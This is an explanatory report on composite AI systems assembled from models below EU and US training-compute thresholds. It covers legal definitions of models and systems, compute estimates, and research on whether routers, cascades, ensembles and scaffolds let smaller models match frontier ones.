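# Composite AI systems built from individually unregulated models and tools

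## What is a composite AI system, and what does a law regulate when it regulates a model?

A composite AI system gets its capability from several models, or from models joined to tools and control software. A chat assistant that searches the web and runs code is one example. Lawmakers in the European Union and several US states have placed some of their heaviest AI duties on single models, which they identify mainly by the amount of computation used in training. A company can therefore combine several models that each fall below the threshold, and the resulting system may perform comparably to a model above it. Whether it does is an empirical question, and evidence that several top models together outperform the best one of them does not settle it.

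The split between models and systems entered European law in stages. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it tied duties to uses, so software that screens job applicants would face strict rules but a spam filter would not. Uuk (2026) recounts in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that the proposal had no place for a general model underlying thousands of applications at once. His organisation, the Future of Life Institute, and others pointed out this gap in a consultation that August. The deal that negotiators reached in December 2023 added duties for the makers of general-purpose AI models, the Act's category for models that competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. High-risk systems now fall under the Act because of their intended use, and the most powerful models because of their capabilities. Mondaq's *New Era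 Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares a high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft and a powerful model to a jet engine that can go into many craft. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't address how to treat a high-risk system built from several less powerful models.

### The parts, in one insurance claim

Suppose a driver photographs a dented car door and sends a claim through an insurer's app. A language model in the app summarises the driver's account and drafts a reply. The model itself is only a set of parameters (numbers adjusted during training) and an architecture (the arrangement of calculations that uses them). The AI system is the whole app, including its upload screen, its policy database and the settings that connect its parts. The app also uses a narrow model, which can only estimate repair costs from photographs. The language model runs inside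 a scaffold, or harness, which is software that lets it plan the steps of the claim, call the cost estimator, keep notes and retry failed lookups.

The insurer also has choices about which model does what. With a router, a question about opening hours goes to a cheap model and a dispute over fault goes to an expensive one. With a cascade, the cheap model always goes first, and the software passes the claim up only if the answer looks unreliable. With an ensemble, three models each judge whether the dent is old damage and the software takes the majority verdict. (One model run three times also counts as an ensemble.)

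Researchers mostly call such assemblies "compound AI systems". The survey *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) adopts a 2024 definition by Zaharia and colleagues, "systems that tackle AI tasks using multiple interacting components", and notes that people use the term interchangeably with multi-agent systems and language model pipelines. In *AI System-to-Model Innovation*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Schiestle and Imbrie (2025) narrow this broad definition in two ways. Each component must take inputs or produce outputs of a different form from those of the whole system, and any processing of data outside the models must also happen outside the training routine. Taken literally, the first requirement would exclude a simple router over chat models, since each model takes a question and returns an answer, as the whole system does. But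 Schiestle and Imbrie count separately trained models under an independent gate as a compound system, so their definition seems to depend mainly on the training requirement.

They also give an example of why the choice of form matters. To detect objects, the maker of a self-driving car can train one network per sensor and combine the predictions, or train a single network that fuses all the sensor data. The two designs can be direct substitutes for that task, but under a law that considers only models, the first car would have several small models and the second would have one larger one.

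Much of what shapes a composite system's behaviour involves no training. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) describes the orchestration code that coordinates model calls and lists what developers configure in it: prompt templates, routing policies, and sampling parameters such as temperature, which governs how varied the output is. The two dominant patterns are retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches documents and adds them to the model's input, and prompt chaining, in which the output of one prompt feeds the next. A developer can change any of this in an afternoon without changing the model's weights.

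### Where the model ends

In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) investigated what laws and papers mean by the two terms. They searched three academic databases for papers from 2012 onwards in which a term such as "definition" or "taxonomy" appeared within four words of "AI model", "AI system" or a synonym. Removing duplicates and papers on narrow applications left 896 records, of which they kept 37. They also manually reviewed more than 80 documents from governments, standards bodies, intergovernmental organisations and NGOs, with the EU, the US and China as the main jurisdictions.

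Sun and colleagues counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model", with some double counting. Far fewer are independent, because most official definitions derive from the OECD's, which drew on a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. In the textbook, a model is a representation of the world that helps an agent predict what its actions will do. The OECD kept roughly that meaning in 2019. In a single 2024 memorandum, however, it used "model" for a component of a system, a representation, a mapping from inputs to outputs, a model of the environment, and the policy that selects actions. The OECD acknowledged this looseness and said its definition of a system deliberately left liability aside. EU lawmakers then aligned the AI Act's definition of a system with the OECD's and gave model makers and system makers different duties. Sun and colleagues conclude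 that because the boundary between model and system is unclear, regulators may misallocate duties or leave gaps.

In one of their cases, guilt depended on where the court drew the boundary. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion chatbot, of producing obscene materials for profit. They had built the app on another company's language model and argued that the explicit content was inherent in that model. The court looked instead at the system prompts (standing instructions to the model), safety settings and interaction design that the developers had added.

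Sun and colleagues propose that, for present-day neural networks, a model is the trained parameters plus the architecture needed to run them. They define a system as one or more models, an interface that takes inputs from an environment and delivers outputs to it, and the configuration that connects these and any further components. They count weights and adapters (small sets of extra trained parameters that a developer attaches to a finished model) as part of the model, but not system prompts, temperature settings or retrieval databases. Input and output filters are a doubtful case, since some consist of fixed rules and others of trained parameters. Under these definitions, AI agents, which join models to memory, planning modules or tools, are clearly systems.

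The most useful part for composite systems is the grouping rule, which treats trained components as one model if they work together to produce a single inference and cannot perform it alone. A mixture-of-experts model, in which an internal gate activates only some blocks of parameters (the experts) for each piece of text, is therefore one model. Schiestle and Imbrie reach a similar result by looking at how the gate was trained. They count the whole as a model if the gate learned together with the experts, and as a compound system if it chooses among separately trained models. They use this test to resolve an old argument over whether OpenAI's GPT-4 was one model or eight. The two tests could still give different results for experts that a developer trains separately and then fuses.

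These definitions don't bind regulators, but Sun and colleagues suggest that the European Commission could adopt them through updated guidelines. They concede that others might call the boundaries they draw arbitrary, and they leave open when a modified model becomes a new one. Still, the definitions follow how engineers build these products, and legislators can still regulate systems explicitly where the word "model" is too narrow. Sun and colleagues recommend doing that rather than broadening the meaning of "model".

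### Three meanings of "unregulated"

People who say that a composite system is built from unregulated parts may be describing any of three situations, and a remedy for one may not work for the others.

A model may fall below a regulatory threshold. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the indicative criterion for a general-purpose model is training compute above 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication) together with the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. Under the Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to match the capabilities of the most advanced models, which makes it a systemic-risk model. US state laws on frontier models set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP. A general-purpose model between the two European thresholds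 is still partly regulated. Its maker must write technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, keep a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, although Uuk notes that only the last two duties apply to free and open-source releases. The maker does not have to meet the additional requirements for systemic-risk models, which cover model evaluations, adversarial testing, incident reports and cybersecurity. The upper European threshold may also change. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* in April 2026 that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. Raising the threshold would leave more models, and so more combinations of models, below it.

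A model may also fall outside the legal definition however much compute was used to train it. The European Commission gives examples trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the indicative figure: a model that only transcribes speech, one that only plays chess, and one that only simulates weather. None can competently perform a wide range of tasks, so none is a general-purpose model. A model that only predicts protein structures would presumably be excluded for the same reason.

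In other cases, a component carries heavy duties, but these stay with its maker rather than passing to the integrator, the person or company that assembles models and tools into a system. In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Writing a scaffold uses no training compute, so it does not meet this test. The integrator may well have separate duties for the finished system because of how it is used.

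### Counting the computation

For some large language models of the ordinary "dense" kind, which use all their parameters on every token (a token is a short piece of text), the European Commission accepts a simple estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, running the model forward takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working backwards to adjust the parameters takes about four more, which gives the 6.

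Size and data count equally in this product, so a smaller model trained on more data can exceed a threshold that a larger model does not. In the Commission's worked examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, just under the lower European threshold. A model with only 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is over it.

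Training a model with 49 billion active parameters takes 6 × 49 billion, or about 2.9 × 10^11, FLOP per token. The model reaches the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP at about 34 trillion tokens and the American threshold of 10^26 at about 340 trillion. Two of the small models in the Commission's examples trained on 36 trillion tokens, so developers have already used enough data to take a model of this size past the European threshold. Reaching the American threshold would take more than nine times as much.

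The figure is approximate. "Active" parameters are those a mixture-of-experts model uses on any one token, and the model may hold several times more in total. Using the active count for P is a common shortcut, but the Commission states the formula only for dense models. The worked example also leaves out reinforcement learning after the main training run, in which the model generates many attempts and learns from their scores. The EU count generally includes this compute, so a model that the formula puts well under the threshold may actually be closer to it. The EU also allows providers' estimates to be off by up to 30%.

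### Four example systems

Four invented systems cover the main combinations.

| System | What it consists of | Training compute | Why it might escape model duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A router over four general-purpose models from different developers | 4 × 10^24 FLOP for each model | Every model is below 10^25 |
| B | The same four models merged into one set of weights | 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP if the four count together | In the EU it probably does not; it is below 10^26 |
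| C | One company's scaffold around another company's model | Above 10^26 FLOP for the model, none for the scaffold | The duties stay with the model's maker |
| D | A general-purpose model that directs narrow scientific tools | Below 10^25 FLOP for the general model | The general model is below 10^25 and the tools are outside the definition |

Each model in A is substantial, since by the formula above 4 × 10^24 FLOP would train a model with 49 billion active parameters on nearly 14 trillion tokens. A and B start from the same four models and the same total computation, and differ only in how the models are joined. In A the four models remain separate and usable alone, so under Sun and colleagues' test A is a system containing four models. B is a single model, and the Commission's guidelines add up the compute used to train the models that were merged. B is more useful as a test of the counting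 rule than as an example of a likely product, because merging, for instance by averaging corresponding parameters, requires compatible architectures, which models from four unrelated developers will seldom have.

Only C has a model above every threshold. For C, it is unresolved who is responsible for capability that the scaffold adds after the model's maker has finished its own tests. In D, the general model might plan an experiment and pass a protein sequence to a structure predictor, so the specialist knowledge would come from tools that no general-purpose threshold covers. D also raises the question, which Sun and colleagues left unresolved, of whether the tools available to an agent are part of the system.

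## Can several smaller models together match a frontier model?

Combinations of small models have come close to much larger ones on some tasks, but most of the widely quoted results come from systems that include a frontier model. As of December 2026, there seems to be no published test that compares models known to be below a regulatory threshold with the best single model of the same month, on hard tasks and at equal cost. The evidence about System A, the router over four models of 4 × 10^24 FLOP each, is therefore indirect.

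Trask makes the boldest case for combinations in *Today's Frontier AI companies will never exceed the AI capability frontier again*. He claims that networks of smaller models already beat every frontier system on speed, accuracy and cost, because different models make different mistakes and these tend to cancel out. He adds that any new top model can be added to the network, so no single company can stay ahead of it. That may be true, but the network would then contain a frontier model. Trask's own recipe combines a frontier model, a cheaper frontier model and the leading open-source one. Even if it works, it doesn't show what models below a threshold can do together.

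### Routers

Because a router returns one model's answer unchanged, it can gain accuracy only if its models are good at different things, and it cannot solve a problem that none of them can solve. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, writes this limit as

accuracy ≤ 1 − β

where β is the share of questions on which every model fails. Suppose the best model in a pool is right 80% of the time and all the models fail together on 8% of questions. A perfect router would score 92%, so no router over that pool can add more than 12 points. The same limit applies to cascades and votes, because they also return an answer that one of the models gave.

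Real routers tend to fall well short of perfect ones. Chen tested four of them on a pool of 15 models, using a mix of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. The best single model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, scored 92.3% on the full set, and a perfect router would have scored 96.7%. On questions it had not trained on, a simple text classifier scored 90.6% and the best single model 90.1%, a difference within the noise. Two stronger classifiers did worse than always using the best model. The fourth router, GPT-5-mini, received a short description of each model's strengths and sent every question to the same top model. Chen argues that routers struggle because the wording of a question carries little information about which model will be right when good models disagree. Routers may do better when the kinds of request differ more obviously.

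Routing has a better record at saving money. In *RouteLLM* (2024), Ong and colleagues used human preferences between pairs of answers to train a router to choose between GPT-4 and the much smaller Mixtral 8x7B. The router cut costs by more than half in some cases with little loss of quality. GPT-4, a frontier model at the time, was both one of the router's two options and the standard it had to match.

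NVIDIA's NeMo Switchyard follows the same pattern but can change models in the middle of a task. It still sends the hard steps to a frontier model. In Business Standard's example of a coding agent, a strong model reads the repository and plans a fix, a smaller model writes the code, and the strong model is used again only if the tests fail. NVIDIA reports frontier-level accuracy at roughly a third of the cost of running Opus 4.8 alone, but this result comes from internal benchmarks that nobody has audited. The saving can disappear if the small model fails several times before the router switches back to the strong one.

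### Cascades

What a cascade saves depends on how often it calls the strong model. If a cheap call costs 1, a strong call costs 20, and the cascade passes on 20% of requests, the average cost is

1 + 0.2 × 20 = 5

This is a quarter of the cost of always calling the strong model. The cascade calls the cheap model for every request, so it stops saving money once it passes more than 95% of requests on to the strong model.

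The benefit of a cascade also depends on how the software checks the cheap model's answers. Chen paired GPT-5-nano, which was right 74.8% of the time when it answered five times and took the most common answer, with Opus 4.8, which was right 92.1% of the time. The cascade used the level of agreement among the five cheap answers to decide which requests to pass to Opus. Given one right and one wrong answer, this measure ranked the right one higher about 90% of the time. On held-out questions, the cascade was 11.4 points more accurate than a system that spent the same money but passed requests on at random. When Chen added noise to the check until it was barely better than chance, the advantage shrank to about one point. Never calling Opus gave the lowest cost per correct answer, so the cascade is worth building only for a buyer who needs more accuracy than the cheap model provides.

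*FrugalGPT* (2023), an early landmark by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, matched GPT-4's accuracy at up to 98% lower cost, or beat it by 4% at the same cost. A cascade can outperform its top model because cheaper models are sometimes right where the strongest one is wrong. But FrugalGPT's cascade still included GPT-4. A law that covers the top model still covers the cascade's most capable part, which just runs less often. If an integrator removes the top model, the system can answer at most what the remaining models can answer between them.

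### Voting and shared errors

Suppose five models are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. A majority vote is right when at least three of them are right, which happens with probability

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

If the five models always fail on the same questions, the vote is right 70% of the time, the same as one model. Real pools fall between this case and fully independent errors. Suppose all five fail together on 20% of questions and err independently on the rest. To average 70% overall, each model must be right on 87.5% of those remaining questions, and the majority vote is then right about 79% of the time overall. Adding more such models cannot raise that above 80%.

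Chen measured how often current models fail together. The largest pool had 67 models, from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 down to small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Choosing a correct answer whenever at least one model produced it would therefore have scored 94.8%, compared with 83.6% for the best single model. On 63 hard programming problems, 18 models all failed on the same five. These counts are small, and the 95% interval for the shared failure rate in mathematics runs from 3% to 8%.

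Multiple-choice tests can make a pool of models look more capable than it is. When Chen gave 52 models 130 graduate-level science questions with answer options, for each question at least one model chose the right answer. With that many models, some will pick the right option by luck. Chen then asked 79 of these questions without the options, and no model gave the right answer to ten of them.

People who build ensembles often look at how strongly the errors of two models correlate, and take a low figure as a sign that combining them will pay. Chen proves that for three or more models these pairwise figures cannot determine the ceiling. A small invented case shows why. Take three models and four equally common types of question:

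| Question type | Models that fail in pool X | Models that fail in pool Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | None |
| 2 | A | B and C |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | A and B |

In both pools, each model answers half the questions correctly and any two models fail together on a quarter of all questions, so the pairwise correlations are identical. Yet a perfect router would score 75% in pool X and 100% in pool Y, where at least one model answers each question correctly. A majority vote would also score 75% in pool X, but only 25% in pool Y, because most of the models are wrong on the other questions.

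Small models seem to have a milder form of pool Y's problem. *OrchSLM* (Zhang and Yao, 2026) tested seven models with at most 9 billion parameters and compared many rules for combining their answers, including plain votes, votes weighted by past accuracy, and using the answer of whichever model was most consistent with itself. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, at least one model had the right answer 78.5% of the time, but the best rule selected it only 43.3% of the time. On competition mathematics the gap was just 6 points, because one model was clearly the strongest and the best rule mostly used its answers. Adding models made it more likely that at least one had the right answer, but it also added wrong answers that looked well supported, and the accuracy of the combination typically peaked at three or four models.

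Zhang and Yao did not test a frontier model. As a rough comparison, the best single model in Chen's pool scored 84.6% on a selected subset of GPQA, while the seven small models would have scored 78.5% even with perfect selection. The question sets differ and the small models date from 2024, so the size of the difference means little.

Voting works better when the members are about equally good. Chen formed all 455 groups of three from the 15-model pool and found that a plain vote scored on average 10 points below the group's best member on hard questions and 2 points below on the easier mix, since two weak models can outvote a strong one. But when Chen used six models of similar accuracy, votes among three different models beat votes among three answers from the best single model by 2.7 points on average. On competition mathematics, the advantage was smaller and not statistically significant.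 These results are mildly encouraging for System A, whose four models had the same training compute, although equal compute doesn't guarantee equal skill.

### Systems that write a new answer

The 1 − β limit doesn't cover systems that merge answers or build on drafts, since their output may be one that no single model produced. *Mixture-of-Agents* (2024) by Wang and colleagues describes the best-known early example. Several models answer a question, each model in the next layer reads all the answers and writes a better one, and a last model writes the final version. Using only open-weight models, the system scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 57.5% for GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released a month earlier.

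This is probably the historical result most relevant to a compute threshold. One of the six members was Llama 3 70B, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6 × P × D formula. Not every developer in the pool published a token count, but GPT-4o presumably took much more training compute than any of the six. The result's weakness is its benchmark, AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares answers to ordinary chat instructions. A high score shows that the judge preferred the answers, but it may reveal little about difficult reasoning.

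A later result also undermines the idea that the mixing produced the gain. In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025), Li and colleagues replaced the different models with repeated answers from the best one, a design called Self-MoA. It outperformed the mixture by 6.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and by an average of 3.8% across several other benchmarks. In Chen's summary of their explanation, a weaker model adds variety but lowers the average quality of the drafts, so mixing helps only if the models are similarly good.

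More recent systems have scored higher, nearly all with frontier components. In 2025, Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, built a search that decides at each step whether to improve an existing answer or start a new one, and which model should do it. The same year, researchers at NVIDIA and the University of Hong Kong trained ToolOrchestra, an orchestrator with 8 billion parameters that decides which tools and models to call. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a solver for ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles. *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion* (Thomas) reports on a product of OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models. In the product, a panel of models researches a question, a judge model compares their reports, and one model writes the final answer.

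| System | Models inside | Benchmark | Combined score | Single-model baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana AI's search | o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 | ARC-AGI-2, up to 250 attempts | Over 30% | 23% (o4-mini, sampled repeatedly) |
| ToolOrchestra | An 8B orchestrator that can call GPT-5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 37.1% | 35.1% (GPT-5) |
| Land | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3, Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2, two attempts | 72.9% at $38.99 a task | 54.2% at $15.72 (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
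| Thomas, top panel | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5; Opus 4.8 writes | DRACO research tasks | 69.0% | 65.3% (Fable 5) |
| Thomas, budget panel | Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro; Opus 4.8 writes | DRACO research tasks | 64.7% | 65.3% (Fable 5) |

Sakana AI's figures count a puzzle as solved if any attempt was right, so they measure whether the models can produce a correct answer but not whether the system can select it. ToolOrchestra's 8-billion-parameter orchestrator is very small by regulatory standards, but it could pass hard questions to the model it narrowly beat.

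Land's solver makes up to 29 attempts at each puzzle, using text, pictures or code. Three judges, all running GPT-5.2, then read the full reasoning behind every attempt, and each picks two answers, which may include a new one assembled from parts of several attempts. Judging the attempts together solved seven more test items than a majority vote would have, because the most common answer was often wrong on the hardest puzzles. However, 21 of the 29 attempts came from GPT-5.2, so the system is largely one frontier model used in several ways. Ordinary GPT-5.2 at its highest setting scored 52.9% for $1.90 a task, about a twentieth of Land's cost. Land expects the solver's advantage to shrink as base models improve, and says new releases had already narrowed it by the time of writing.

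The budget panel comes closest to a same-month test. By Thomas's account, it came within a point of Anthropic's Fable 5 at half the cost and clearly beat both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 working alone. But Opus 4.8 wrote the panel's final answers. As a control, Thomas used Opus 4.8 to merge two of its own runs, and this scored 65.5%, against 58.8% for one run. That is slightly more than the budget panel scored, so a good part of the gain seems to come from having a strong model merge several reports, whichever models wrote them. (The next section covers what repeated runs of one model can add.) The budget panel has yet to be tested with one of its own members writing the final answers.

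The comparison has smaller problems too. The figures are the vendor's own, and Fable 5's score covers only 93 of the 100 tasks because its content filters blocked the other seven. The benchmark also has no long-running tasks, and Thomas concedes that Fable does best on those. He also says that Fusion is not a drop-in replacement for Fable.

### Tests without a frontier model

In *Diversity over Scale*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) come closest to testing small models by themselves. They gave five open-weight models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, each from a different developer, 22 Kaggle competitions that require writing a machine-learning program. In each round, every model receives the best program so far, notes from the model that wrote it, and a log of recent crashes. Each model then writes a new version, and an automatic scorer keeps the best one if it beats the current program. The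 scorer removes most of the selection problem that Zhang and Yao found, because it runs the programs and measures their performance.

After 200 rounds the results were as follows:

| Run | Starting error removed | Competitions with a medal | Cost per competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small models together | 38.1% | 4 of 22 | $1.42 |
| Best small model alone (Qwen 3.5 9B) | 27.6% | 3 of 22 | $0.41 |
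| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.4% | 2 of 22 | $0.58 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B-A10B | 41.4% | 6 of 22 | $1.90 |

The ensemble beat the 70-billion-parameter model in 19 of 21 competitions. Its final error was typically 7.1% worse than that of the 122-billion-parameter model, at 75% of the cost. Its advantage over its own best member, Qwen 3.5 9B, was less convincing. It won 13 of 20 competitions against that model, which could easily be chance (p = 0.26). The ensemble also wrote 1,000 programs per competition, while each single model wrote 200, and Nananukul and Kejriwal didn't test Qwen 3.5 9B with 1,000. But they show that single models stall. Qwen 3.5 9B spent 86% of its rounds in stretches of at least 20 without an improvement, so extra rounds might not have helped it much.

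A side experiment supports the value of variety. The five models tried to speed up a piece of low-level code on a simulated chip, and none made any real progress alone. Together they cut the running time by 11.1% when the feedback indicated only that a program was wrong, and by 8.3% when it also identified the failing check. The 122-billion-parameter model cut it by 30.5% with the sparser feedback but made no progress with the fuller feedback.

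The small and larger models in this experiment are probably all below the 10^25 FLOP compute threshold. The five small models are far below it. Even if trained on 36 trillion tokens, the largest amount in the European Commission's worked examples, a model with 12 billion parameters would use only 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Qwen 3.5 122B-A10B, one of the larger models, uses about 10 billion parameters per token, so by the same formula it would need about 167 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Llama 3.3 70B would need about 24 trillion, and Meta reports around 15 trillion.

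Nananukul and Kejriwal can compare their ensemble only loosely with frontier models. They note that the best agents built on those models win medals in up to 80% of these competitions, compared with 18% for the ensemble. But those agents ran for 12 to 24 hours per attempt, while the ensemble ran on one laptop without a graphics processor, so the difference is not due to the models alone.

Fang, Wei and Chen (2026) compare open models with a frontier model in *Harnessing the Wisdom of LLM Crowds through Complementarity-Driven Iterative Collaboration*. One model drafts an answer, a coordinator identifies what is wrong with it, and their system passes the draft to the model with the best record on that kind of problem, for up to six rounds. The system also checks whether changing models helped. With mid-size open models, it matched GPT-5.2's average score on four benchmarks at about a seventh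 of the estimated cost per query. It also beat repeated self-correction by a single model on every benchmark, so the gain didn't come only from having more attempts.

This is a real result for combinations without a frontier member, but it does not compare them with a frontier model from the same month. GPT-5.2 was already in use in December 2025, and newer models had overtaken it by the following summer. The benchmarks include MMLU and MATH-500, which are old enough that strong models score close to the maximum, so matching scores may hide a large difference on harder work. Fang and colleagues estimated the costs from standardised prices and did not hold spending equal.

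An earlier effort, *The Avengers* (2025), combined ten models of about 7 billion parameters each. It sorted questions into clusters by meaning, recorded how well each model did on each cluster, and used those scores and a vote to produce an answer. It needed no neural network training and beat trained routers by at least 8% on unfamiliar kinds of question. Its results were "highly competitive", but they date from May 2025, so they have little bearing on the models of late 2026.

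### How far behind are open-weight models?

An integrator who wants to avoid regulated models will probably start with open-weight ones, so the gap between these and the best closed models roughly measures how much a combination has to make up. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models had trailed the leading models by about three months on average. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated four to eight months that December. Both estimates are averages across many tasks and are now about a year old.

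Some open-weight models exceed the regulatory thresholds. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, for example, with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the upper European threshold. If the best open models are above the threshold, models below it will be further behind frontier models than these estimates suggest.

Tests from 2026 show that the gap between open models and frontier models depends heavily on the task. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) found that single open-weight models matched the strongest closed ones at writing rules to detect cyberattacks if they had enough turns, so a task like this doesn't require combining models. GLM-5.3-flash matched them for less than a tenth of the cost. But on *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), a collection of problems that models tend to get wrong, closed models were more accurate than even the open models that score as well as they do on other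 benchmarks. The best open model reached about 74% on text problems, and open models fell further behind on problems that included images. For the same evaluation cost, however, several open models did better than the frontier models.

It is also unclear how much the open models differ from one another. In a test of cancer treatment decisions, *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) found that any two of GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.6-Plus gave the same verdict in roughly 80% of cases. Some of that agreement will be on correct verdicts, and two of the three models share a developer. Still, a vote among these three would contain less independent judgment than the number of models suggests. GLM-5.1 scored 0.325 on the test and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.372, at 5.5 times the cost, so GLM-5.1 would have needed to improve to match it.

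Complementary skills are more likely to be found in the cyberattack benchmark, whose workflow has several stages, such as identifying the attack technique, choosing which data tables to search and writing the final rule. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* found that the best results across these stages came from six different models. It describes routing each stage to the model that does it best as the natural next step, but does not test this.

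## How much do scaffolding and extra computation at run time add to one model?

Some of the gain in the combined systems above came from running one strong model more than once, as when Thomas had Opus 4.8 merge two of its own research reports. Extra runs use inference compute, the computation used each time a trained model runs, but the legal thresholds count only training compute. The gain can be large on tasks where software can check the answer, such as writing code. On other tasks it is usually much smaller, and much of the apparent gain from better scaffolding is noise or comes from fixing a bad setup.

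### What a scaffold does

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. A scaffold carries out some of that text as actions and puts the results back into the model's input. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a program that prints the wrong date on invoices. The work might go like this:

1. The scaffold sends the model the request, some standing instructions and a list of tools. The model writes a plan.
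2. The model writes a command, such as a search for the date function, and the scaffold runs it.
3. The scaffold adds the search results to the model's input, and the model chooses its next command.
4. The model writes a note that the fault is in the time-zone setting, and the scaffold saves it.
5. The model edits the code, and the scaffold runs the program's tests.
6. If a test fails, the scaffold returns the error message and the model tries again, until the tests pass or the budget runs out.

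*MedicalHarness* (2026) summarizes a harness's role as deciding what the model sees, how its actions run, and when the work stops. The saved note matters because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. On a long job the scaffold has to drop older messages or replace them with a summary, which developers call compaction.

Scaffolds differ mostly in how much they add to this loop. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes several that the research organisation uses to measure how long a task AI agents can complete. ReAct is the bare loop of acting, reading the result and acting again. In Triframe, one copy of the model advises before every step, several propose actions, and others rate the proposals, and only the highest-rated action runs. Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding tool, is a simple loop that can start helper agents to search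 the code or plan.

### Many attempts at one task

The simplest way to spend more inference compute is to run the same model on the same task many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5% chance of answering correctly on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts is correct is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

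The formula applies to one task at a time, so applying it to an average success rate can mislead. Suppose a model succeeds 10% of the time on half of a set of tasks and never on the other half. Its average is also 5%, but 50 attempts at each task will solve just under half of the set, and more attempts will never solve the half on which the model always fails.

The larger difficulty is finding the right answer among the 50. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) lists a few kinds of work with a reliable check: software can run code against tests, a proof assistant can verify each step of a formal proof, and a grader can compare a number with an answer key. Outside a benchmark, there is rarely an answer key. Without a check, the system usually has to take a vote among the answers. If the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, more attempts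 make the vote more likely to return the wrong one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites earlier work that found this pattern in mathematics and code. As the number of samples grew, the share of problems with at least one right answer kept rising, but the share solved by voting, or by using a model trained to score answers, levelled off well below it.

When a check is imperfect, the answers it accepts are least reliable on the hardest tasks. For example, a test suite might accept every correct program and 2% of incorrect ones. If the model writes a correct program 5% of the time, the first program the tests accept is correct about 72% of the time. If the model succeeds only once in a thousand attempts, that figure falls to about 5%, because the tests accept about 20 incorrect programs for every correct one.

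*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) shows formally that drawing more samples from a model makes a right answer more likely to appear but no easier to recognise, and that ordinary software such as a proof checker can identify it. A developer could therefore use a weak model and a proof checker instead of a frontier model, provided that the weak model sometimes finds the proof.

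### Larger budgets with the scaffold held fixed

The most careful recent test of inference compute alone is *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). It gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI the same ReAct-style scaffold, far larger token budgets than usual and up to 999 chances to submit an answer. The scaffold reported whether each submission was correct in half the runs and only acknowledged the submission in the other half. The gains below are in percentage points, averaged over the models.

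| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Budget tested, tokens | Gain from larger budget | Gain from resubmitting, no feedback | Gain from resubmitting, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1M | 10M | 11.7 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64K | 5M | 11.9 | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 | 8.4 | 12.4 |
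| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16M | 30M | 0.3 | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16K | 10M | 0.3 | 12.7 | 15.7 |

The software benchmarks gain little here partly because their usual token budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on the same two benchmarks when measured from 1 million tokens instead. HealthBench's usual budget is tiny, but using hundreds of times as many tokens made almost no difference.

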